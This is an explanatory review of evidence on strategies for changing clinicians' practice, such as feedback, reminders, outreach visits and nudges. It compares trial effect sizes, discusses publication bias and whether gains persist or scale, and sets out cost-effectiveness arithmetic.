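Researchers have not shown that any of the four strategies is better than the rest. The strategies' typical gains range from about 3 to 11 percentage points, but the trials differ in so many ways that the ranking could easily change if someone tested all four on the same problem. Adding a second strategy probably helps in most cases, though usually by less than it would achieve on its own. Reviewers disagree about this, partly because they have compared different things.

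### The headline results

| Strategy | Review | Trials | Summary measure | Gain in points | Spread or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | Cochrane, 2025 | 177 | Median | 2.7 | Interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6 |
| Audit and feedback | Cochrane, 2025 | 177 | Weighted mean | 6.2 | 95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2 |
| On-screen reminders | Cochrane, 2009 | 28 | Median | 4.2 | Interquartile range 0.8 to 18.8 |
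| On-screen reminders | Kwan and colleagues, 2020 | 122 | Mean | 5.8 | 95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6 |
| Computer-generated paper reminders | Arditi and colleagues, 2017 | 40 comparisons | Median | 6.8 | Interquartile range 3.8 to 17.5 |
| Manual paper reminders | Cochrane, 2019 | 39 comparisons | Median | 8.5 | Interquartile range 2.5 to 20.6 |
| Outreach visits | O'Brien and colleagues, 2007 | 28 | Median | 5.6 | Interquartile range 3.0 to 9.0 |
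| Outreach visits, prescribing only | Rome and colleagues, 2025 | 36 | Median | 4.0 | Interquartile range 0.3 to 11.3 |
| Opinion leaders | Flodgren and colleagues, 2019 | 18 | Median | 10.8 | Interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6 |

Educational meetings also tend to help. Squires, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions*, report that 12 of 15 studies in a 2009 Cochrane review favoured meetings over a control group. Printed materials have a weaker record, with 7 of 11 comparisons favouring them in a 2004 review of guideline implementation by Grimshaw and colleagues.

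### Why the table is not a ranking

The median gain was 10.8 points for opinion leaders and 2.7 for feedback, but part of that gap comes from how the reviewers summarised the trials. Flodgren and colleagues took one figure from each opinion leader trial, while the feedback reviewers counted every targeted practice, including minor ones. The mean gain in the same feedback trials was 6.2 points, but there is no matching mean for opinion leaders.

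The control groups differ too. Ten of the opinion leader trials compared opinion leaders plus other strategies with no intervention, so the gain is the effect of the whole package. Most feedback trials also tested packages, but with different contents.

Researchers also used the strategies on different problems. Feedback trials often targeted prescribing or test-ordering. Most opinion leader trials took place in hospitals, and some concerned childbirth or pain relief. Different problems start from different baselines, which can make two equally good strategies appear to differ. Suppose each strategy persuades clinicians to provide recommended care on one in ten of the occasions when they would otherwise have omitted it. A strategy tested where clinicians already provide the care 20% of the time will gain 8 percentage points, and one tested at 70% will gain 3.

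The trials also come from different periods. The best-known opinion leader trial dates from 1991, while the feedback estimate includes trials up to 2020. If clinicians in control groups now routinely receive prompts and reports, the same strategy will show a smaller gain in a new trial.

Even without these differences, the evidence for a ranking would be weak. The interquartile ranges for feedback and opinion leaders overlap between 3.5 and 8.6 points, and a few unusual results could shift the median of 18 trials. *Achieving change in primary care*, which summarises 91 reviews, gives a single range of effect sizes, 2% to 9%, for feedback, reminders, outreach visits and educational meetings used on their own.

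Few trials compare strategies directly, but those that do avoid most of these problems. In an Ontario trial, opinion leaders outperformed feedback by about 15 points. In eight trials, programmes with outreach visits did slightly better than other strategies, usually feedback. If anything, these results suggest that a personal approach works better than feedback. But the Ontario trial covered only 16 hospitals, and many of the outreach programmes also used other strategies.

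### Three strategies in one trial

A trial in Boston and Los Angeles, known as BEARI, tested three strategies on the same problem at the same time. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, although these drugs do not help. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that education may do little about this if doctors already know the guidelines. The researchers therefore tried strategies that rely on something other than knowledge:

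- Suggested alternatives: the record system offered the doctor a set of treatments other than antibiotics.
- Required justification: the system asked a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic to type a reason into the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: doctors received emails that compared their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The first two are kinds of on-screen reminder and the third is a kind of feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices, with 248 clinicians, to the eight possible combinations of the strategies, from none to all three, for 18 months. In this arrangement, called a factorial design, about half of the practices receive each strategy, so every practice helps to estimate the effect of all three. All the clinicians also received some education about the guidelines.

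| Group | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with control, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Required justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Required justification had the largest estimated effect, but the three confidence intervals overlap too much for even this trial to rank the strategies. The trial does provide good evidence that justification and peer comparison both work. The evidence for suggested alternatives is weaker, because the prescribing trend in that group was not clearly different from the trend in the control group.

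Prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 percentage points, more than the extra reduction from any of the strategies. The education and the doctors' knowledge that researchers were counting their prescriptions may both have contributed. An earlier, smaller pilot of the same three strategies, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found a larger drop for conditions that do not call for antibiotics, from 24.7% to 5.2%. The researchers could not link that drop to any of the three strategies.

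Some practices received more than one strategy, so the main trial could also test whether the strategies strengthened or weakened one another. The researchers found no significant sign of either, which is mildly encouraging for combinations because it suggests that a second strategy still helps where a first is in place. But the test was weak because the trial had about six practices for each combination, and a factorial trial needs about four times as many practices to detect an interaction as to detect a strategy's own effect of the same size.

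The gains from the three strategies cannot simply be added together. The estimated reductions total 17.2 percentage points, but the control practices were prescribing unnecessary antibiotics at only 13.1% of visits by the end of the study, so a practice that used all three strategies could not achieve the full sum.

The comparison looked different a year after the strategies stopped, when Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, examined prescribing again. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, an announcement from the university of some of the researchers, gives these rates:

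| Group | Rate when the strategies stopped | Rate 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14% | 12% |
| Required justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group had been prescribing about 8 points less than the control group, but a year later the gap was under 2 points. The peer comparison group kept more than half of its advantage and was the only one of the three groups that still did significantly better than the control group, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

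The strategy with the largest estimated effect during the trial therefore lost most of that effect once the trial ended. This fits the older evidence that reminders work only while they are running. A possible explanation, which the trial did not test, is that a doctor who no longer has to type a reason can go back to prescribing as she did before, whereas one who has learned that her best colleagues rarely prescribe antibiotics for colds still knows it. The simplest response is Linder's suggestion to leave the strategies in place permanently.

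### Do larger packages have larger effects?

Health services often combine strategies because clinicians may have several reasons for not following a recommendation. A doctor may be unsure what the guideline recommends, forget it during a busy clinic and have patients who want something else. Combining strategies could address all three problems.

Research now usually tests combinations of strategies. Ashcraft, Goodrich and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of experimentally tested implementation strategies*, classified the strategies in 129 rigorous studies using a list of 70. The groups that received the most support got an average of about eight strategies. *Use and effects of implementation strategies for practice guidelines in nursing* found that only five of 41 studies of guidelines for nurses tested a single strategy.

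The first large statistical check on whether all this effort pays off was the 2004 review by Grimshaw and colleagues. It included 235 studies, and 208 of them contributed to an analysis of package size:

| Number of components | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 3 | 46 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 or more | 15 |

The reviewers ranked studies by effect size and tested whether the ranks differed with the number of strategies in a package. They found no clear relationship, whether the control group had received nothing (p = 0.18) or several strategies (p = 0.69). Single strategies did better than the control in 53 of 62 comparisons (85%), and packages did so in 74 of 92 (80%). Among the single strategies, reminders did better than the control in 30 of 33 comparisons and feedback in all seven, but these counts don't measure how large the gains were.

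Failing to find a relationship between the number of components and the effect doesn't show that none exists. In a later review of strategies to improve the use of scans for joint and muscle problems, French and colleagues estimated that each extra component changed the effect by −2.51, with a confidence interval from −11.58 to 6.56. That range is consistent with extra components helping, harming or making no difference.

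Squires and colleagues collected 25 reviews on the question, including these two, and concluded there was "no compelling evidence" in favour of packages. Only three of the reviews had used statistical tests. Squires and colleagues classed each of the others by the share of its studies with positive results, as generally effective (more than two thirds), mixed, or generally ineffective (fewer than one third).

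Twenty-three reviews allowed a comparison of how packages of strategies and single strategies had each performed against control groups. Packages and single strategies fell into the same class in 15 of these reviews. Single strategies came out ahead in six of the other eight, but a small change in the data would have reversed some of those results. In one review of preventive care, single strategies did better than a control in 72% of comparisons, and packages did so in four out of six (67%). Four out of six was exactly on the boundary between classes, so one more positive result for packages would have reversed the verdict.

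By contrast, trials that compared a package directly with a single strategy tended to favour the package. Eight reviews included such trials, and together they favoured the package in 39 of 62 cases, although some trials may be counted twice. But many of these trials compared the package with a weak alternative. In O'Brien and colleagues' review of outreach visits, the package did better in all 12 comparisons, but seven of them were against printed materials. Outreach visits should work better than printed materials even if the rest of the package adds nothing. *The effectiveness of implementation strategies in improving preconception and antenatal preventive care* has the same weakness, since its results on smoking favour combinations over meetings or materials alone.

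A health service needs to compare a package with its best single component to find out whether the package is worthwhile. The 2006 version of the feedback review comes closest to this comparison, with 19 studies that compared feedback alone with a package. The package did better in only six, but many of these trials may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If feedback alone brings adherence to 45% and a second strategy raises it to 48%, a trial needs about 4,300 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for clustering.

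### Why the reviews disagree

The 2025 feedback review found larger effects in trials with more co-interventions. Cochrane's 2009 review of on-screen reminders did not, which SUPPORT Summaries' *Do on-screen, point of care computer reminders improve the processes of care* (2015) describes as surprising. In 18 comparisons, reminders alone improved adherence by a median of 5.7 points compared with usual care. In 14 others, both groups received some other strategy and one group also received reminders, and the median gain from adding reminders was 1.9 points. That figure excludes whatever the other strategy had already achieved, so it doesn't show that single strategies are more effective than packages, although Squires and colleagues list it as a case in which they were.

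In an invented example, feedback alone raises adherence from 40% to 45%, reminders alone raise it to 46%, and both together raise it to 48%. The combination works better than either strategy alone, but reminders add only 3 points to feedback, half of the 6 they add on their own.

Other reviews show a similar pattern:

| Strategy | Median gain when used alone (interquartile range) | Median gain when added to other strategies (interquartile range) |
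|---|---|---|
| On-screen reminders | 5.7 (2.0 to 24.0) | 1.9 (0.0 to 6.2) |
| Computer-generated paper reminders | 11.0 (5.4 to 20.0) | 4.0 (3.0 to 6.0) |
| Manual paper reminders | 8.5 (2.5 to 20.6) | 4.2 (−1.1 to 5.5) |
| Opinion leaders | 9.15 (−0.3 to 15) | 7.1 (−1.4 to 19) |

All four medians are smaller in the second column, but none is zero.

*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Implementation Strategies* (Kovacs, Strobl and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller average effect for packages of strategies than for single ones. Across 36 studies of guidelines for long-term diseases in primary care, the effect was 0.27 standard deviations for single strategies (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.38) and 0.13 for packages (0.06 to 0.19). By a standard conversion, these would be gains of about 12 and 6 percentage points from a baseline of 40%. The difference is probably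 larger than chance would produce, but it comes from comparing separate trials. Ivanova, Deurloo and Lanting (2026), in *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, rate the review's quality as low and describe the evidence on combinations as mixed across the 13 reviews they examined.

Heath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies to improve the implementation of preventive care in primary care*, lean towards packages of strategies. They studied advice and referrals for smoking, alcohol, weight and exercise, and found odds ratios of 3.10 for packages (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 5.99), 3.46 for reminders alone (1.72 to 6.96) and 1.89 for education alone (1.46 to 2.46). They preferred packages because that result held up when they changed the analysis. But their data can't show which is better, because the intervals are wide and all three overlap.

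Reviewers can also read the same evidence differently. A 2005 review of antibiotic prescribing concluded that combined strategies produced moderate changes and single strategies small ones, and *Effective implementation of research into practice*, an overview of reviews, repeats that conclusion. Squires and colleagues found that 57% of the studies of combined strategies in the same review were positive, compared with 44% for single strategies, and classed both as mixed. Johnson and May, who drew on 67 reviews and a theory of how new practices become routine, recommend combining strategies that change what colleagues expect of one another.

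### Testing the explanations

Packages may have had disappointing results because researchers save them for stubborn problems. This would make packages look weak in comparisons between trials, but not within a trial that tests a package and a single strategy on the same problem. The evidence partly fits this explanation. Packages do worse in the between-trial comparison by Kovacs and colleagues and better in most of the direct comparisons, although the 19 feedback studies are an exception.

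Selection can also bias results in favour of larger packages, if the teams that can afford more components also have more enthusiastic hospitals. This could explain why the feedback review found larger effects in trials with more co-interventions. Reviewers could find that packages are better, worse or no different depending on which bias is stronger in the trials they review, even if the true benefit of adding a component were always the same.

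It also matters whether the components address different barriers. A lecture, a leaflet and an email about a guideline count as three components, but they all just tell doctors what the guideline recommends. Such packages seem to be common. Among the 129 most intensive programmes in the studies that Ashcraft and colleagues reviewed, the two most frequent components were educational materials (99 programmes) and educational meetings (96). More education is unlikely to help much where doctors already know the recommendation, as most of the Ontario obstetricians did. The three strategies in the antibiotic trial had more distinct purposes, which may be why the researchers saw no sign that they interfered with one another.

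Counting components cannot test this idea, because a second leaflet and a hard stop each add one to the count. Researchers also disagree on what to count. Squires and colleagues point out that one person may classify an intervention as a single strategy while another classifies it as a combination.

Squires and colleagues advise health services to find out why clinicians are not following the recommendation before choosing a strategy, or a small package of strategies, that addresses those reasons. A service that is unsure whether it needs one strategy or two can estimate the effect of each in a factorial trial. This takes about as many practices as a trial of one strategy, provided that neither strategy changes the other's effect very much.

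## Why do effects vary so much, and do they hold at scale?

Chance accounts for only a small part of the variation between trials, and reviewers cannot explain most of the rest. A health service can therefore be fairly sure of the average gain across many projects but still have little idea what its next project will achieve. Published averages probably also overstate what large programmes will achieve. The clearest evidence comes from trials of "nudges", light-touch messages aimed mostly at the public. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but 1.4 in trials run by two government units, and selective publication explains most of the difference.

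### The average effect and the next effect

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect. Someone planning a single project needs a prediction interval, which is the range that will probably contain the true effect of a new, similar project. This range reflects both differences between projects and uncertainty about the average.

Suppose that the average gain is 6 points and that the true effects of different projects have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −10 and 22 points, which is the prediction interval. More trials would make the estimate of the average more precise but would hardly narrow this range. The confidence interval for the average would shrink from about 4.4 to 7.6 points with 100 large trials to about 5.2 to 6.8 with 400, but 23% of projects would still make practice worse and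 31% would still gain more than 10 points.

Real effects are more lopsided than the invented bell curve. In the decision support trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, the average gain was 5.8 points, while the top quarter of trials gained 10 to 62 points. The top quarter of the bell curve starts at a similar level, about 11 points, but a gain of 62 would be seven standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. For such data, a symmetrical interval understates the chance of a very large gain and probably overstates the chance of harm, so the quartiles of past results are a safer guide.

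Reviews more often report I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. It was 76% in the decision support trials, but it doesn't show how many points apart the effects are. If a typical trial has a standard error of 4.5 points, an I² of 76% implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the trials are much larger and have a standard error of 1.1 points, the same I² implies a standard deviation of only about 2 points. With an average effect of 6 points, the prediction interval would then be 2 to 10 points, and nearly every project would succeed.

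### What could explain the variation?

The best-supported explanation is that effects are larger where there is more room for improvement. Gains were larger when baseline adherence was low in every version of Cochrane's feedback review, and 3.2 points larger in the decision support trials. Yet when Kwan and colleagues included baseline adherence and paediatric settings in their model of those trials, the unexplained variation hardly changed.

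A factor can affect the result and still explain very little of the variation. If half the projects in the invented example have low baselines and gain 3.2 points more than the others, baseline accounts for only 4% of the variance. Removing its influence would lower the standard deviation from 8 points to 7.8.

The type of behaviour does not explain much either, at least in broad categories. Average gains from decision support ranged only from 4.4 points for prescribing to 7.1 for documentation. Results also vary widely within a single type, as Xu and colleagues found for antibiotic prescribing in primary care. Finer distinctions may explain more. Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014), in *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*, mention tentative evidence that feedback has less effect on complex changes, such as those requiring special skills. They also cite an observational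 study in which clinicians at first followed recommendations less when these clashed with their values, but improved more on them after feedback, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

Effects may also depend, perhaps heavily, on whether the strategy addresses the reason clinicians omit the care, but existing trials are poorly suited to testing this. Duncan and colleagues examined 942 behaviours targeted in feedback trials and found that researchers used much the same techniques for all kinds of behaviour. If few researchers adapt the strategy to the problem, reviewers cannot tell whether adapting it helps. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of ways to reduce low-value care, found no credible difference between interventions based on a theory and other interventions. However, a team can cite a theory of behaviour without finding out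 what is stopping doctors in its own clinics from changing.

The influence of delivery quality is equally hard to test, because meta-regression can use only what trials record, and trial reports leave out so much. In 33 of the 98 comparisons that Ivers and colleagues analysed, it was unclear who had delivered the feedback. Kwan and colleagues want future trials of decision support to report how many alerts doctors get per visit, how much training they have had in using the record system, and how burnt out they are.

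Some differences between settings seem to predict the size of effects, but not reliably. Gains from decision support were 3.7 points larger in American trials than elsewhere, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. In an earlier review, Kwan and colleagues found larger gains at institutions with long experience of clinical computing, but the association was absent when they repeated the analysis with more trials. Findings on clinicians' professions have also been inconsistent. Ivers and colleagues estimated in 2014 that feedback improved practice by 11 points among physicians and 24 among other professionals, whereas the 2012 Cochrane review had found little difference in many of the same trials.

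Chance accounts for about a quarter of the variation among the decision support trials, based on the I² statistic, and it matters most for the extreme results. A 40-point gain in a trial is probably due to good luck as well as a good programme, so a hospital that copied the programme exactly would probably see a smaller gain.

Meta-regression also has a more general weakness called aggregation bias, which means that an association across trials may not hold within them. Suppose trials with younger doctors report larger gains. This could happen because those trials took place in teaching hospitals, even if younger and older doctors improved equally within every trial. A hospital would then gain nothing by aiming its programme at younger doctors.

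### What did more trials add?

Later trials of feedback could have explained why it works in some places and not in others. Ivers and colleagues checked whether they had with a cumulative analysis, adding trials in order of publication and recalculating the median gain each time.

| Trials published up to | Comparisons | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 51 | 5.7 (1.7 to 10.9) |
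| 2006 | 86 | 3.5 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| 2010 | 98 | 4.4 (1.0 to 10.9) |

They judged that the estimate had become stable by about 2003, after 30 trials. After the next 32 trials, the median had changed by little more than a point. The interquartile range did not narrow either, as one would expect if most of the spread reflects real differences between projects.

The researchers also repeated their meta-regression for trials up to 2002, 2006 and 2010, and concluded that the newer trials had added little about which kinds of feedback work best. They accuse the field of habitually "re-invent[ing] the wheel". By 2002, for example, feedback already seemed to work better when it came from a supervisor or respected colleague and when it combined a goal with an action plan. Only six of the 32 later trials had such a person deliver the feedback, and none combined a goal with a plan. These trials used money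 and clinicians' time that could have gone towards unanswered questions.

The charge that the later trials were uninformative is largely fair but slightly overstated. In 2002, feedback had a larger estimated effect when it aimed to increase a behaviour (19 points) than when it aimed to reduce one (13 points). By 2006 the order had reversed, with estimates of 16 and 22 points. The advantage of feedback from a supervisor or respected colleague was not statistically significant in 2002 but was by 2006.

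A result can also be consistent across analyses and still be wrong. More frequent feedback was associated with larger effects in all three meta-regressions, but the much larger 2025 Cochrane review did not confirm this. If researchers had stopped in 2010, planners would have been too confident in frequent feedback.

Ivers and colleagues accept that trials against usual care can still be worthwhile in neglected settings or professions. A local trial can also help the hospital that runs it, even if it adds nothing to general knowledge, because the average effect at other hospitals is a poor guide to the effect at that one.

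### Testing one version against another

The proposed remedy was to run trials comparing different versions of feedback. Ivers, Sales and colleagues describe a large trial in which some doctors saw their results next to the median of their peers and others saw theirs next to the level reached by the top 10%. Care improved more among those who saw the top 10%.

Trials comparing two versions of a feedback report have to be large, because the versions will usually differ less in effect than feedback differs from no feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 47% adherence, a trial needs about 9,700 patients per group if it allocates patients individually. If it allocates whole practices, with 50 patients in each and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, it needs about 34,000 patients, or 670 practices, per group, which is more than most research teams can recruit.

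Implementation laboratories can reach such numbers at low cost because they run inside large services that already send feedback. All the clinicians receive feedback, so managers may be more willing to take part than in a trial that gives it to only half of the clinicians. *Reinvigorating stagnant science* (Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding a "meta-laboratory" so that the work of separate laboratories would build up into general knowledge.

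The results so far are modest. Cochrane's current review draws only two conclusions about design from head-to-head trials, and the reviewers say their advice on design needs confirmation. Meanwhile, the number of feedback trials in the review rose from 140 in 2012 to 292 in 2025. The analysis stops at June 2020, little more than a year after Grimshaw and colleagues made their proposal, so it is too early to say whether the laboratories have produced little or their findings are not yet in the review.

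### Small trials and selective publication

Average effects may also be too high because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Journals may reject them, or researchers may never write them up. This publication bias distorts the results of small trials most. Suppose a strategy truly adds 2 points and journals publish only statistically significant gains. A small trial with a standard error of 3 points would need a gain of at least 5.9 points to be published, so the published small trials would report an average gain of about 7 points. A large trial with a standard error of 0.5 points would need a gain of only about 1 point, so the published average for such trials would be very close to 2.

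As expected, decision support trials with fewer patients than the median trial had larger gains, by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.3). If the small and large trials contributed equally to the overall average of 5.8, the larger ones gained about 4 points. Publication bias could explain the difference, or it could be that research teams can give each clinic more help when there are only a few. Either way, a service planning a large programme should expect a smaller gain than the overall average.

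To measure publication bias directly, researchers need a complete set of trials that includes the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained one from two "nudge units" in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. A nudge changes how people see a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, one unit rewrote an email asking members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan, making it shorter and more personal.

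The units kept a record of every trial they ran. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials with 26 trials from academic journals, applying the same rules to both groups. They excluded nudges that changed a default, which tend to have larger effects. The working paper of the same title, by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), describes the two groups in detail:

| | Academic journals | Government units |
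|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Participants | About 505,000 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median gain that a trial had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average uptake in the control group | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Most of the academic trials were too small to detect a gain of the size that the government units typically achieved. They also showed signs of selective publication. The strongest result fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance in nine of the papers and just below it in only two. The units' trials showed no such jump at the threshold. In the working paper, a trial with no significant result had an estimated chance of only about 10% of being published.

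Selective publication, made worse by the small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the two averages, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. The working paper had attributed the whole gap to it, but the published analysis attributes most of the remainder to the nudges themselves. For instance, academics more often used in-person contact, while the units relied on letters and emails. Academic involvement made no apparent difference, since the federal unit's trials gained 1.0 point on average whether or not university staff took part.

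People who know the published literature may therefore expect too much. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average gain in the unit trials, the median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the actual gain. People who ran nudges for a living gave a median of 1.95 points.

Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a broad collection of published nudge studies and argued that no evidence of an effect remained after proper correction for publication bias. That conclusion seems too strong for nudges in general, because the complete records of the two units show a small average gain that chance cannot explain.

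How far these results apply to clinicians is uncertain. Most nudges are a single message to a member of the public, whereas an outreach visitor talks with a doctor and may return. Selective publication may also be weaker in the clinical literature, where a quarter of the published results on feedback show no gain. But a feedback trial often reports several practices, and one good result may be enough to get the whole trial published, including the poor results. The clinical effects are probably somewhat exaggerated, though a gap as large as the one for nudges is unlikely.

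### What else changes at scale?

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, combined 123 trials, about half by academics and half by government agencies, and again found larger effects in the academic ones, by 5.7 points. They argue that publication bias and the type of nudge do not fully explain the gap. Differences in how motivated people were to begin with and how broadly researchers measured the outcome also helped explain it.

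Nudges had smaller effects where few people in the control group did what the nudge encouraged, which is the opposite of the finding for clinicians. The researchers argue that a nudge helps people who already want to act but forget or put it off, and does little for those who do not want to. In two large trials, text messages about COVID-19 vaccination had less effect on people who had not recently had a flu jab and on people in Republican-leaning counties, groups that tended to be less willing to have the vaccine.

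Both findings about baselines could be right. In the academic nudge trials, DellaVigna and Linos found hints that effects were largest where 20% to 60% of the control group acted, and smaller above or below that range. Many clinical trials with a "low" baseline may fall within it, since the median control group in the decision support trials was at 39.4%. The reasons for low adherence probably differ as well, and a low baseline is promising only if the strategy can address them. Someone who has gone months without a vaccine may well have decided against it, which is rarely why a doctor leaves out a blood test.

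The breadth of the outcome matters because a message may change where or when people act rather than whether they do. The first vaccination trial, with 187,134 patients of a Californian health provider, shows how much difference this can make:

| Vaccinations counted | Gain from reminders |
|---|---|
| At the provider, within four weeks | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 1.0 point |
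| Over eight weeks | 0.05 points (not statistically significant) |

The reminders did not noticeably increase the number of people vaccinated by week eight. Most of the apparent gain came from people who would have had the vaccine elsewhere, and nearly all the rest from people who would have had it a few weeks later. Earlier vaccination may still be valuable during an epidemic.

Trials in health care can also count earlier care as additional care. If a reminder leads a doctor to order a cholesterol test today instead of at the next visit, a trial that counts tests at each visit records a gain. Trials that follow all eligible patients for a year, and include care from other providers, avoid most of this error. The error matters less for decisions that doctors cannot postpone, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold.

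### Does the effect last after the strategy ends?

There is little evidence on whether effects last, and the findings differ between strategies. The early reminder trials found no lasting improvement once the reminders stopped. In the follow-up of the Boston and Los Angeles antibiotic trial, required justification had lost most of its effect after a year, while peer comparison had kept more than half of its advantage.

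Feedback or an outreach visit may leave a doctor with new knowledge or a new habit, but a reminder usually does not. That knowledge goes out of date, however, and staff who join later will have missed it.

Feedback trials provide some indirect evidence that effects can outlast the intervention. In almost half of the trials that Ivers and colleagues analysed, clinicians received feedback only once, so any gain measured afterwards had persisted after the feedback, if only for weeks or months. These trials cannot show how quickly the gain fades because their length of follow-up varied.

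A difference between groups can also disappear because the control group catches up. This happened in the vaccination trial, where the people who had received reminders remained vaccinated. If the difference disappears because doctors' prescribing drifts back towards its old level, patients lose the benefit. The gap between groups at the end of follow-up is not enough to distinguish these cases, so trials of persistence need to report each group's adherence over time.

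## When is a small improvement worth having?

A gain of a few percentage points is worth paying for when the recommended care does patients a lot of good, or when the strategy reaches many clinicians cheaply. Pharmacists' visits to English general practices were good value when they promoted a drug that prolongs life in heart failure, but probably cost more than they saved when the aim was to switch patients to cheaper antidepressants. A letter to high prescribers of antibiotics cut their prescribing by only 3.3%, but the savings on drugs were about 20 times the cost of printing and postage. There is much less direct evidence that such gains improve patients' health.

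### From a gain in adherence to a gain in health

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 eligible patients, and on-screen prompts raise adherence by 5.8 percentage points, the average in trials of decision support. Then 58 more patients get the treatment. If doctors have to treat 50 patients to prevent one heart attack, the extra treatment prevents about one.

In a clinic with about 1,000 eligible patients, the prompts would prevent about one heart attack, a difference nobody there would notice. The same improvement among a million eligible patients would prevent about 1,160. The benefit also depends heavily on the treatment. If doctors have to treat 500 patients to prevent one heart attack, the prompts would prevent one for about every 8,600 eligible patients instead of every 1,000.

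Even these figures may be too high, because they are correct only if the additional patients benefit as much as those in the trials of the treatment. Some will stop taking the drug. Others may be frail or have other illnesses, which could be why their doctors had not prescribed it.

### What trials have found for patients

Thirty of the decision support trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed reported yes-or-no clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding, readmission or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points (interquartile range −0.7 to 1.9). Average blood pressure also barely changed, with the lower (diastolic) reading falling by a median of 1 mm Hg and the upper (systolic) reading rising by 1. Guideline programmes for long-term diseases also had little to no effect on patients' health, according to the overview by Ivanova and colleagues.

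Serious events such as heart attacks would hardly change even if the prompts worked, but the share of patients who reach their blood pressure target should improve more. If a third of the 58 additional patients reached their target, the improvement would be about 1.9 points. The median of 0.3 covers both kinds of outcome, so it is hard to say how disappointing it is.

Single trials rarely detect a benefit because they have low statistical power, but this does not explain the low median. The results of small trials scatter widely in both directions, which makes the median imprecise without pulling it towards zero. A rough calculation from the interquartile range suggests that the true median could be between about −0.6 and 1.2 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

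Short follow-up could hide some benefits. A statin takes years to prevent many heart attacks, so a one-year trial would miss most of its effect. But blood pressure drugs work within weeks, so short follow-up is a poor explanation for the blood pressure results.

The link between the prompted action and the patient's health may also be weak. If a prompt leads a doctor to order a cholesterol test, the patient benefits only if the result is high, the doctor prescribes a drug and the patient takes it. If half of the remaining patients drop out at each step, 58 extra tests lead to about seven extra patients on treatment. Small gains in adherence and weak links probably explain most of the result, although Kwan and colleagues did not test the explanations against one another.

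### Weighing the gain against the cost

A health service can estimate whether a strategy is worthwhile with a simple calculation:

net value = occasions reached × gain in adherence × value of each changed decision − cost of delivery

For example, a reminder that appears 10,000 times a year and raises adherence by 4 percentage points changes 400 decisions. If each changed decision is worth £30 and the reminder costs £5,000 a year to run, the net value is £7,000 a year. If the same reminder appears only 1,000 times, it loses £3,800 a year.

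Whether a small improvement is worth having depends partly on how much of clinicians' time it takes. If a prompt takes ten seconds to read and raises adherence by 5.8 percentage points, clinicians spend almost three minutes reading prompts for each additional patient who gets the care. That is well worth it for a vaccination but may be too long for an extra line in the notes.

### Outreach visits in English general practices

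*When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?* (Mason, Freemantle and colleagues, 2001) calculates the cost-effectiveness of outreach visits. In a randomised trial in 69 English practices, community pharmacists visited doctors to promote prescribing guidelines. Adherence rose by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.7), and the visits cost about $608 per practice for each guideline.

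One guideline recommended ACE inhibitors, which prolong life in patients with heart failure. Another recommended older antidepressants instead of newer ones that cost more and had no demonstrated advantage. The table shows what the visits would achieve in an average practice in one year:

| | ACE inhibitors | Older antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 55 | 142 |
| Additional patients treated as recommended | 2.8 | 7.4 |
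| Cost of visits per additional patient | $214 | $82 |
| Effect on treatment costs per patient | $1,035 more | $75 less |
| Years of life gained per patient | 0.48 | 0 |

Visits to persuade doctors made ACE inhibitor treatment only slightly worse value, raising its cost from $2,156 to $2,602 per year of life gained. For antidepressants, the service would spend $82 to save $75.

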